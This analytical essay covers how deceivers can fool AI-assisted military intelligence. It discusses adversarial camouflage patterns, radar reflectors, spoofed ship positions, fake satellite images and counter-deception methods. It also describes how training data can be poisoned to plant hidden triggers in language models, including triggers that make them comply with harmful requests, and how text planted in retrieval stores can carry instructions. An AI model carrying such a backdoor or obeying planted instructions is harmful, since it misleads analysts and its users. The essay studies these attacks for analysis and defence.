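The two teams got different results partly because they ran different tests. Du and colleagues computed their patterns from hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they tested them, taken from the same heights. The RAND team computed its patterns from pictures of other places, mostly without allowing for changes in size, and printed one type at about a fortieth of its size in the original pictures. Its failure shows how easily such patterns stop working, but not that a better one would have failed too. A launcher crew's situation would be between those of the two teams, since it can photograph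 its own wood as often as it likes but cannot choose the rival's camera or model.

Some of the RAND prints worked when the team photographed them up close with a phone. They made the model report many objects that were not there, rather than hiding real ones. At that range, a sheet of paper was a sort of decoy that fooled only machines, and it would be far cheaper than a plywood launcher if anyone could make it work from the air.

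### Ordinary concealment as the alternative

Zhang and colleagues conclude that patterns designed to hide objects are a smaller danger to the US military than the academic literature implies, because an opponent can often get a better result for less money with ordinary methods. A net like the French army's, for example, works against human analysts and several kinds of sensor as well as image models, and its owner doesn't need to know anything about the rival's software.

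For pictures this is a judgement, since Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test camouflage alongside the patterns. The RAND team did compare methods directly for sound, using a model that identifies who is speaking in a recording. The model was right 82 per cent of the time. Specially computed noise, too faint for a listener to notice, reduced its accuracy to 70 per cent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the computed noise was designed for a model that transcribes speech, but an attacker with the wrong information about a rival's system would face the same problem.

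### Measured colours and a bound of 13.3 per cent

Shrestha and colleagues tried to correct two weaknesses of earlier studies. Many of those studies had assumed that a printer could reproduce almost any colour. The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less vivid than those specified. They then computed patterns using only colours their printer could produce. They also compared every pattern with an ordinary printed design of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the vehicle.

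Limiting the colours had mixed effects on the patterns in simulation. It made them more effective against three of the six standard pixel-labelling models, but less effective against two of the four object detectors and a model that takes text prompts. In the team's tests, neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained these differences.

In the team's main run, the printable pattern succeeded against the detectors 3 to 5 per cent of the time, and an ordinary design 1 to 5 per cent. The gap was never more than 2 percentage points. Against the pixel-labelling models, it ranged from 2 to 60 points. A reported "attack success" can therefore reflect a real weakness in the model, or just a sheet of paper blocking the view.

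The team then printed the pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them with and without it. It scored the photographs with one of the detectors. In 21 pairs, the scaled distance matched the heights in the simulation, and the detector found the vehicle every time, pattern or no pattern. With no successes in 21 attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is

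1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

If the pattern's true success rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and a higher rate would make such a run even less likely. The test is therefore strong evidence against the pattern hiding, say, half of all vehicles under these conditions.

The 21 straight failures do not show that the pattern never works. Its simulated success rate for near-vertical views was 12.1 per cent, and at that rate a run of 21 failures would occur about once in 15 tries. Shrestha and colleagues therefore say only that they did not detect transfer from simulation to print. Three more failures would have been enough to exclude the simulated rate. The team took three more pairs, but from a simulated height below the intended range. The detector found the clean vehicle in two of them, and the pattern worked in one of those two.

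The limit of 13.3 per cent also relies on the 21 pairs being independent, but they came from only seven camera positions under different lighting. If camera position alone determined the result, there would be only seven independent trials, and the limit would rise to 35 per cent. The limit does not apply to full-sized vehicles outdoors, cameras at a slant, or the pixel-labelling models that the pattern fooled more often in simulation.

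Even a 13.3 per cent success rate would give a launcher crew little protection. If the pattern had an independent chance of working on each drone pass, the launcher would escape three passes in a row about once in 420 attempts.

### Why the optical method does not carry over to radar

A printed pattern works by changing the colours that reach a camera. Ink barely affects radar echoes, so to change a radar image the crew needs something else, such as corner reflectors. These are sets of three metal plates that send a pulse back the way it came and appear as bright spots. A reflector's echo depends on the direction of the radar, which the crew may not know.

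Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, found that researchers had run such attacks on radar recognition models only in simulation, even though many papers called them "physical". Most earlier simulations also assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle and could point the reflectors straight at it. Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption in their own simulation, where an attacker with full knowledge of the model and four reflectors on or near the target fooled it 69.1 per cent of the time.

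The figure is impressive for an attacker who does not know the angle, but fooling a recognition model only means making it misidentify the target. If the model mistakes a launcher for a tank, its owner still learns the location of something worth bombing.

RAND's simulation suggests that a pattern that fools a model might work only until the model is retrained on it. Zhang and colleagues added the echo of a reflector about 30 centimetres wide to the centre of vehicles in radar images, and the model's average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. When they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it recovered to 56 per cent. Reflectors placed at random in the scene made no difference.

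The two teams disagree about whether the reflectors would be easy to notice. Lemeire and colleagues argue that people find radar images hard to read, so the attacker has less need to be subtle. Zhang and colleagues at RAND think the bright spots would attract attention, since they usually come from man-made objects and even simple software can find them. The RAND argument seems stronger for a launcher in an empty forest than for one in a town, where many things reflect radar brightly.

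### Height, angle and the wrong model

Height is probably the hardest limit to overcome. The simulated results below are for a camera looking almost straight down and a pixel-labelling model that Shrestha and colleagues attacked directly.

| Height of the camera | Share of vehicles the model lost |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

The underlying problem is that too few pixels would cover the pattern in a satellite image. The team's decal was 2 metres wide and about 24 pixels across when seen from a height of 60 metres. At the half-metre resolution of Planet's SkySats, it would be only four pixels across, and its fine detail would blur away. To span 24 pixels, it would have to be 12 metres wide, on a launcher that is 20 metres long and much narrower. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patterns meant for very distant cameras would need to be at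 least as big as football fields. Patterns of that size might suit a bunker or a hangar but would not fit on a truck.

The pattern's success also depended on the camera's angle. Across all heights, it worked 29 per cent of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, 4 per cent of the time at 40 to 50 degrees, and never beyond 60. The searcher chooses the angle and can circle the vehicle with a drone. Film makes it even harder for the crew to stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of frames would still let the model identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. The gaps might be longer in practice, because the model would tend to fail on similar frames together, but a moving drone would soon have a different view.

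A pattern computed against one model may also have little effect on another. Shrestha and colleagues tested their pattern on five pixel-labelling models they had not attacked directly. It beat the ordinary design by 60 percentage points on one and by less than 5 on three others. The crew has no good way to find out which kind of model the rival is using. If no missile arrives, the pattern may have worked, or clouds may have blocked the satellite's view. The rival can replace or retrain its model at any time. Zhang and colleagues expect a software update to take hours once the rival has recognised an attack.

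Bright patterns are also conspicuous to people, so their usefulness depends on who looks at the pictures. If analysts examine only what the model flags, which is realistic when searching a whole country, they will never see a truck that a garish sheet hides from the model. But a few random checks would be enough to expose the pattern, and the rival could then search specifically for trucks with strange sheets on their roofs. A heat sensor or radar might also detect a truck that the camera model missed.

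### Whether newer models are harder to fool

Most of these experiments used detectors that are several years old. Newer vision-language models learn from pictures and text together, and their users can describe in words what they want to find. These models might rely on a wider range of cues, which would make them harder to fool with a pattern computed against an older detector.

Lou and colleagues offer some support for this. To fool YOLOv3, an older detector, they computed a pattern that covered large parts of a car's body, then tested it in a driving simulator from 5 to 20 metres away. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.525 to 0.023, and several other conventional detectors that the team had not attacked directly did almost as badly. Two models trained for broad use were much more resistant. The score fell from 0.939 to 0.675 for GLIP, which matches parts of a picture to words, and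 from 0.899 to 0.742 for DINO, even though the pattern was meant for a different model. An attacker with a copy of GLIP could target it directly and would probably do better.

The results of Shrestha and colleagues are less favourable to models that use language. They tested CLIPSeg, which marks whatever part of a picture matches a written description. When the team asked for "a car", an ordinary design on the roof made the model lose 33 per cent of the vehicles it had found before. The printable pattern raised this to 43 per cent, and a pattern in unrestricted colours raised it to 56 per cent. The detectors were barely affected. Being able to reword the description is useful to a searcher, but some wordings fail. When the team asked for "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg did not locate a single vehicle accurately enough to count, with or without a pattern.

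The two studies had different results partly because their tasks differed. One tested whether a model could find a whole car from close by, and the other whether it could trace a vehicle's outline from above. Neither used a large general-purpose model of the kind the US military added to Maven in 2024. An analyst could ask such a model to describe anything odd about a vehicle's roof. It seems likely that a sheet of coloured blotches could then help give the launcher away, though neither study tested this.

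## Corrupting the data that AI analysis learns from and reads

A deceiver who corrupts the data behind a rival's AI system can affect every answer the system gives on a subject, whereas a printed sheet on a launcher's roof affects only the pictures that show that launcher. The false data can go into the examples that train a model, the live readings it interprets, or the documents a language model reads when it writes an assessment. The owner of the launcher in the wood might try to slip pictures of similar launchers, labelled as lorries, into the rival's training images, or it might transmit a false position. It might also publish a few local news stories saying that the missile unit has moved north, and hope that a language model repeats them to an analyst.

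### Poisoned examples and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means placing false or crafted examples in the data a model learns from. The simplest kind changes the labels. If enough pictures of launchers are labelled "lorry", the model learns to identify launchers as lorries. This method is crude because the model then misidentifies launchers everywhere, so its owner will notice as soon as they test it on pictures they trust.

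A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is much harder to notice. The deceiver adds training examples that always pair a particular mark with a particular wrong answer. In a well-known laboratory example from 2017, described in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a model read road signs correctly but reported a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a small yellow square. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests because the test data doesn't contain the mark.

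Adversarial patterns exploit a weakness the model already has, whereas poisoning creates a new one. The trigger can therefore be a simple mark that the deceiver chooses in advance, though a camera must still be able to see it. The deceiver does not need a copy of the finished model, but it needs access to the training data months or years before it wants the effect. The error then lasts as long as the model stays in use, and longer if the owner trains the next model on the same data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that such a trigger could lie dormant until a crisis.

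This long delay is also the method's main drawback. Planners of an ordinary deception watch for a reaction and adjust the story, but a poisoner cannot easily find out whether the rival collected the false examples, discarded them or erased their effect with later training. Testing the trigger would show whether the poisoning worked, but it might also reveal the trigger to the rival.

### How many documents it takes

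In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues), which tested whether a deceiver must write more poisoned text to corrupt a larger language model. Researchers used to describe the poison needed as a share of the model's training data, for instance 0.1 per cent. If that were right, larger models would be safer, because they learn from more text and would therefore take more poison to corrupt.

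The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The team wanted the models to write normally unless the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 200 after the trigger. A rise of 50 already means visibly broken text.

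The table's last column shows how many documents of the same average length a deceiver would have needed under the old 0.1 per cent assumption.

| Model's parameters | Training text, in tokens (word fragments) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed at 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
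| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

Two more experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The trigger then made models comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

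The study offers a military deceiver less than its headline number suggests. Gibberish is closer to denial than to deception, since an analyst who gets it knows that something is wrong and can look elsewhere. The launcher's owner would want a calm, plausible paragraph reporting that the wood is empty, which the team did not try to produce. More complicated behaviour may need more documents. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The team also did not test whether a trigger planted in the first round of training survives later rounds, and describes earlier findings on this as inconclusive. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

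Hidden triggers have therefore been shown only in the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) reports that researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI of all kinds mostly where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, but to easier targets. In 2016 users quickly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it, because it learned from its conversations. There is no public case of a deceiver poisoning a military or intelligence model.

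### Classified collections and the models beside them

Anyone can write on the open web, and companies that train language models collect text from it in bulk. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of a typical training collection. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.27 per cent of the training text would be roughly 1,700 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

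The data an intelligence agency collects itself is much harder to reach, because its own satellites take the pictures, its staff label them, and the files stay on a closed network. A deceiver would need an insider, a careless contractor or a way into the network. Poisoning the data might not be the best use of that access. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States observe that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder could slow the system down, flood it with false positives or change the model's parameters directly.

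A closed network can still contain data and models that came from the open web. Labelling data is slow and expensive, so most organisations rely partly on public or commercial datasets. The models also come from outside. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Commercial models like these have usually been trained on large amounts of public text before anyone uses them on secret documents. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that building military systems on commercial models inevitably gives adversaries more ways to attack those systems.

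Replacing a suspect model could also take a long time. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, cite reports that the US military struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude from important systems after the government blacklisted the company in February. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, not about poisoning, but the same difficulty would have kept a poisoned model in use.

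A hider can influence a rival's classified collection of training images without breaking into it, because the hider controls what the rival's satellites photograph. Suppose that for a year every launcher in the province travels under a yellow tarpaulin. The rival's analysts label those pictures correctly, and the model learns that yellow tarpaulins are a strong sign of a launcher. When the hider needs to conceal the launchers, the crews move the tarpaulins to hay lorries. Every label was true, so a check for false labels would find nothing wrong. The method resembles holding harmless exercises until the other side stops worrying about them. It is only an idea, and it would fail if the model had also learned the shape of the launcher.

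### False positions and false sensor readings

Feeding a rival false live data requires much less access, because the deceiver only has to put a signal where the rival's sensors will record it. The rival then sees a ship, vehicle or movement that is not there, or sees one in the wrong place. The error usually lasts only as long as the signal.

Ship positions are easy to falsify because the system that reports them was designed for safety. Large ships regularly broadcast their identity, position and course by radio, under the Automatic Identification System (AIS), to avoid collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites collect the messages, and anyone can buy the resulting tracks. The standard messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a crew can broadcast a false name, and someone else can send messages for a ship that does not exist.

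False navigation signals, by contrast, mislead the ship itself. GPS signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (denial) or imitate them (deception). An imitated signal makes the ship's receiver calculate the wrong position, which the crew then unknowingly broadcasts.

Both kinds have happened. In June 2017, GPS receivers on more than 20 ships in the Black Sea near Novorossiysk placed the ships at an airport. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Harbour webcams showed both ships tied up in Odesa at the time. Nobody has proved who made the tracks. Defender did sail past Crimea a few days later, so the records of its movements contain a false approach and a real one within the same week.

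A false track meant to deceive a watch officer can also corrupt the data used to train later models. If a navy trains a model on several years of AIS data to flag unusual voyages, and nobody has removed the fake voyages, the model will learn from those too.

Armies fed false readings to military computers long before today's AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts how, during the Vietnam War, American computers processed data from US sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply convoys. The project was expensive and at best mildly successful, and the enemy easily spoofed it. Of all the methods in this group, false live data has the best record of use, and in Laos it was used against a military targeting system rather than the public.

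### A fake picture of a ruined base

In early March 2026 Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite pictures on X. They supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike destroyed it. The "after" picture was an AI-made fake. It spread in several languages and drew millions of views.

Investigators exposed the fake by finding the picture it was made from. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), the "before" picture matched a Google Earth view, dated 10 February 2025, of an American naval base in Bahrain, not Qatar. AFP describes a row of cars parked in identical positions in the real and faked pictures. If the faked picture were real, every car would have to have stayed in the same spot for more than a year, including through the explosion. DW also noticed that buildings had changed shape and that the debris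 repeated in a way real debris does not.

The story was partly true, which made the fake harder to dismiss. Iran had attacked the American base in Bahrain, and genuine pictures from the satellite companies Planet and Airbus showed damage there. Satellite companies had also restricted their pictures during the war, so few real ones were available for comparison. One impostor exploited the shortage by posing on X as MizarVision, a real Chinese company that analyses satellite images, and posting invented pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar.

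Neither AFP nor DW reports that the base picture fooled an intelligence service, and it is unlikely to have fooled the American ones, which could telephone the base. A service with its own satellites receives pictures through a channel it controls. To get a fake into that channel, a deceiver would have to break into the ground station or the company that supplies the images, which is much harder than posting one on X. Deceivers are therefore using fabricated satellite images against the public, but using them against a well-equipped service remains a proposal.

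States without good satellites are more exposed, because an intelligence service that relies on commercial images, as Iran did for some of its targeting in 2026, has fewer ways to check a picture. The weaker side is usually in that position. A stronger opponent could in principle use the method to make an empty airfield look full to such a state.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence, because intelligence services rarely announce that they have been fooled. A collection of AI deceptions based on public reports would probably miss the successes, whereas Whaley's collection of deceptions missed the failures. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former leader of the CIA's digital work reports having seen hostile operations against AI first-hand. This account is a reason to believe that such operations take place, but it does not establish whether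 any of them changed an assessment.

### Text planted for language models

A language model that writes assessments usually draws on retrieved documents as well as its training. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks passages from a store of documents, such as news reports or captured papers, and the model writes its answer from them. This keeps answers up to date and lets analysts see the sources, but anyone who can get a document into the store and make it match a likely question can influence the answer.

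If the store includes news sites, the launcher's owner needs only a website to plant false text in it. To plant text in an archive of intercepted messages, the owner has to send messages that it expects the rival to intercept, much as the Soviets did with their imitation radio traffic in 1944. The planted text is a well-written paragraph containing a false statement and perhaps a reference to a real source. It stays in the store until someone removes the document. If an analyst has by then filed a report repeating the paragraph in the same archive, later searches may find the report and treat it as a second source.

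A planted document may do harm beyond the false facts in it, because it can also contain instructions, which some models follow even though they didn't come from the user. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have let the documents guiding its answers leak data.

Repetition is the easiest way to make planted text convincing. Suppose the odds that a military unit has moved north are 1 to 100, and each independent news story saying so doubles them. One story raises the odds to 2 to 100, and ten raise them to 1,024 to 100, or about 10 to 1. If one office wrote all ten, they deserve little more weight than a single story, and a model that counts them separately will greatly overestimate the odds. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but reads far fewer stories in the same time.

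The best-known attempt of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites. Hershkovitz describes how it placed manipulated material in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it to train AI models or a search program may retrieve it. Propaganda normally has to persuade the person who reads it, but here the analyst may never see the original website and may instead meet the claim in a trusted tool's summary. Checking the summary may not help, because the analyst may consult the same corrupted article.

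People are therefore planting such text, but its effect on intelligence work is not known because Hershkovitz's four main cases (Tay, Wikipedia and a public image collection, the Pravda network, and a study of a medical dosing model) do not include an intelligence service. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists corrupted training data and misleading inputs among the faults researchers have observed in experiments, and says these faults would plausibly affect military systems.

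### What Chinese procurement notices show

The effect of planted text depends on how much a military relies on open sources. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. Several were for systems that would help commanders make decisions by analysing news, social media and business data. The buyers wanted to forecast social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One request was for software to predict the "future direction" of certain kinds of events, and others specified "deep web crawling and big data mining".

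A system of this kind reads material that outsiders can write, and it could misread that material even when no one intends to deceive it. The software might interpret a warning that a government publishes to calm a crisis as another sign of coming conflict. Probasco and colleagues think the United States should reconsider how it sends signals to a rival that interprets them this way. They add that the PLA sees these systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Weaker officers may need the systems more but be less able to tell when the output is wrong.

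These notices show what the PLA asked for, which may differ from what it received or uses. Most were for low-budget projects lasting three to six months. The collection leaves out classified purchases, which presumably include the systems fed by the PLA's own satellites, and the researchers chose not to count the requests in each category. The notices suggest that parts of the PLA want to use open data for important judgements, but they don't show that the PLA depends on it.

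### "Counter-AI warfare" and the exercise at Zhurihe

The PLA is also planning to corrupt its opponents' data. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that targets an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power. PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, set out the doctrine in May 2025 and advised attacking all three at once.

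Attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples, and fitting vehicles with coatings and emitters that imitate the radar echo, heat and even engine vibration of another type. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres to exploit the patterns a model has learned. Attacks on computing power range from missiles aimed at data centres to floods of electronic noise that keep the enemy's processors busy. A launcher crew could add to this noise with a few cheap transmitters, since every false signal takes some processing to dismiss.

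An exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, shows part of the doctrine in practice. One night the Blue force fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified as the Red force's artillery, and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the umpires stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. Red had set out decoy guns and what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real troops. Blue had revealed its positions by shooting at them.

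The decoys worked, and nobody at Zhurihe seems to have touched Blue's training data or models. The method was also much the same as Maurin's false radio call at Pokrovsk, which drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker. An exercise is also weaker evidence than a battle. The account comes from the side with an interest in the doctrine, and it leaves unclear whether Blue's officers would have been fooled without the AI. The PLA has practised the parts of counter-AI warfare that resemble ordinary deception. Its researchers have written about poisoned data and hidden triggers (a 2024 study lists both), but the PLA is not known to have used either in an operation.

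PLA writers worry about the same weakness in their own forces. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on AI and amplify biases in its training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers practise overruling bad advice from a machine.

Taiwan would be the weaker side in a war with China, and a writer in its navy's journal has proposed using these methods against the PLA. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, Chang (2026) fears that Chinese AI systems can fill in missing information and so find Taiwanese forces that are hiding to survive the first attacks. Chang recommends polluting the data these systems use and luring them with tactical deception. The idea is sensible because the systems have to infer what they can't observe from patterns in what they can, and Taiwan controls some of those patterns.

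Poisoning also appeals to the stronger side. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI. A weaker state that buys its models abroad, or trains them on data it did not collect, would struggle to detect the poisoning.

### Bresnick and Probasco: data as a military target

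Bresnick and Probasco (2026), two of the researchers who studied the Chinese notices, later argued more broadly in *The Data Is the Target*, published in November, that armed forces which let AI sift huge quantities of information give their opponents a new way to attack them, by corrupting that information. They point out that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI decision-support systems, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

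The argument is mainly about incentives, and on that point it is convincing. A false report has to be very good to fool a commander who reads only a few a day. If software instead reads millions of items and gives the commander a ranked list, a deceiver can try many poor fakes and needs only a few to get through. Speed also helps the deceiver. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

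Despite the incentive to corrupt data, most of the evidence so far that it is becoming a military strategy consists of plans and proposals. False positions, faked pictures and planted text are already in use, but the publicly known victims in recent years have been ships' crews, newspaper readers and chatbot users.

Bresnick and Probasco also expect consequences for civilians, who produce and use much of the same data. A false navigation signal meant for a drone can run a tanker aground. A state that plants false reports about its own missile units may also mislead its own officers when they get answers from AI systems, unless it keeps a reliable record of the false reports.

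## How the better-informed side detects deception

Each extra sensor and each extra day gives the deceiver another chance to make a mistake, and the searcher needs to find only one contradiction. A plywood decoy launcher has to look real to every sensor that might observe it, for as long as it stands. A planted news story about a missile unit moving north has to agree with photographs of the northern roads.

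Contradictory evidence exposes a deception only if somebody takes it seriously. ClearanceJobs' *The Art of Deception* (2020) describes how German counterintelligence officers in the Second World War captured British-trained agents and exploited their radio links. The messages lacked the codes that should have confirmed them, but the British handlers thought up innocent reasons for the omission. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, concluded from psychological research that such behaviour is normal, so a leak seldom ruins a deception that fits the target's expectations.

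### Requiring three sensors to agree

Take the province with 20 launchers and 80 decoys again. A camera accepts 60 per cent of the decoys as real, a heat sensor 50 per cent and a radar 40 per cent, and each recognises 90 per cent of the launchers. Suppose their mistakes are independent, so that a decoy that fools one sensor is no more likely than any other to fool the next. The shares that pass all three are then:

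Decoys: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Launchers: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The searcher's final list has about 15 launchers and 10 decoys, so 60 per cent of the confirmed reports are true, compared with 36 per cent if it used the radar alone. But the searcher misses 27 per cent of the launchers, or more than five of the 20, whereas with the radar alone it would miss two.

| Rule for reporting an object | Launchers reported | Decoys reported | Share of reports that are true |
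|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| Any two of the three sensors | about 19 | 40 | 33% |
| All three sensors | about 15 | about 10 | 60% |
| All three, when one trick fools heat sensor and radar | about 15 | about 19 | 43% |
| All three, when one trick fools every sensor | about 15 | 32 | 31% |

The last two rows show what happens when the sensors' mistakes are not independent. Suppose the hider builds its decoys from scrapped lorries whose engines still run. One lorry supplies both the steel for the radar echo and the heat, so every decoy that fools the radar also fools the heat sensor. Each sensor still accepts the same share of decoys, but 24 per cent now pass all three instead of 12. If every decoy that fools the radar also fools the camera, 40 per cent pass. The searcher would then do better to use the radar alone, which finds more launchers and gives a slightly higher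 share of true reports.

The strict rule is also easy to evade. If one of the three sensors listens for radio messages, a crew can drop off the list by switching off its radio. The searcher therefore has to treat some failed tests as missing evidence rather than as evidence that the object isn't a launcher. It can also keep a second list of objects that failed only one test, for drones to inspect when they have time. In the example, if the sensors' mistakes are independent, this list would contain about 35 objects, five of them launchers.

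### RAND on fusion and speed

Zhang and colleagues at RAND considered a similar combination of optical images, radar and intercepted signals in a hypothetical hunt for one valuable vehicle. They judged that the combination would probably defeat adversarial patterns, because a printed pattern affects only the camera. That judgment is untested, since they studied attacks on each kind of data separately and never ran the three together.

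Zhang and colleagues use a road accident as evidence of how sensor fusion can fail. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues point out that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed.

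Zhang and colleagues recommend that a military system keep a running record of each object and add new reports to it, even if the software's label for the object changes. Suppose a model labels the same vehicle a launcher on Monday, a lorry on Tuesday and a hay wagon on Wednesday. The record would show the label changing, which is a good reason to send a drone. Without the record, each day's report would look unremarkable. They would also run each picture through models at several sizes, since a printed pattern usually works only within a narrow range of sizes. A vehicle detected at one size but missed at another would go to a human analyst.

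They think it matters more for a model's owner to notice and repair failures quickly than to have a flawless model. They draw this lesson from the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar equipment, and the advantage went to the side that recognised the problem sooner and got a replacement into service. For an AI system, they expect a fix to take days to weeks to develop. They give no estimate for how long it takes to notice the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often people check the model's work.

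Analysts find a model's mistakes much sooner if they recheck more of the pictures it dismisses. As a rough example, suppose the model wrongly dismisses five pictures of launchers a day, and analysts always recognise a launcher when they see one. If they recheck a random 1 per cent of everything the model dismisses, they will take about 20 days on average to find the first mistake. Rechecking 10 per cent cuts that to between two and three days. Either way, a software update that takes a few hours adds little to the delay.

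Decoys are easier to learn from than hidden launchers. Zhang and colleagues note that the model's owner can retrain it on an exposed decoy immediately, but can't retrain it on a launcher it missed until somebody finds that launcher another way.

### Old photographs and provoked reactions

A searcher with daily pictures can trace a suspicious object back through earlier photographs, which the hider cannot change. A real launcher should lead back to a base or a tunnel, while a decoy should lead back to a workshop or appear overnight in an empty field. The hider's best response is to take decoys into the tunnel and drive them out with the launchers, so that both have the same history.

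Gaps in the pictures also make a vehicle harder to trace back. Suppose a launcher spent three nights in three different sheds, each time beside a lorry of the same size under the same kind of cover. If the pictures don't show which vehicle is which, the searcher has to guess between two at each shed and has a one in eight chance of tracing the launcher back through all three.

The searcher can also provoke a reaction. If a drone flies low over a real launcher, the crew will probably think the enemy has found them and drive away. Suppose 70 per cent of launchers would move, but only 5 per cent of decoys, because few of them have an engine and a driver. An object that has passed all three sensors has a 60 per cent chance of being real. If it drives off, the chance rises to more than 95 per cent; if it stays put, the chance falls to 32 per cent. Maurin's false radio call at Pokrovsk was this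 kind of probe.

Probing shows the hider which places the searcher suspects, and it can't distinguish a plywood decoy from a real crew with orders to stay still when a drone is overhead.

### Competing hypotheses

Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on an explanation too early. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how well each piece fits each explanation. The analyst then counts only the poor fits and prefers the explanation with the fewest. For the object in the wood, the columns might be "working launcher" and "decoy". A warm engine fits both, so it does not help the analyst choose between them. A month without visitors fits a working launcher badly, so it counts against that explanation.

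Controlled tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging, although the method seems well suited to detecting deception because it lists deception as a separate hypothesis and judges hypotheses by the evidence that contradicts them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captive came from, using 12 clues and the size of each tribe. The likeliest tribe was chosen by nine of the 25 analysts who used the method and eight of the 24 who did not use it and gave a clear answer.

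The method did make analysts more thorough. Of its 25 users, 23 identified all the relevant clues, compared with 17 of 25 in the other group. But only three of the method's users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 in the other group. In the province, an analyst who likewise ignored the four-to-one ratio of decoys to launchers would give an object that had passed all three sensors an 86 per cent chance of being real, when the correct figure is 60 per cent.

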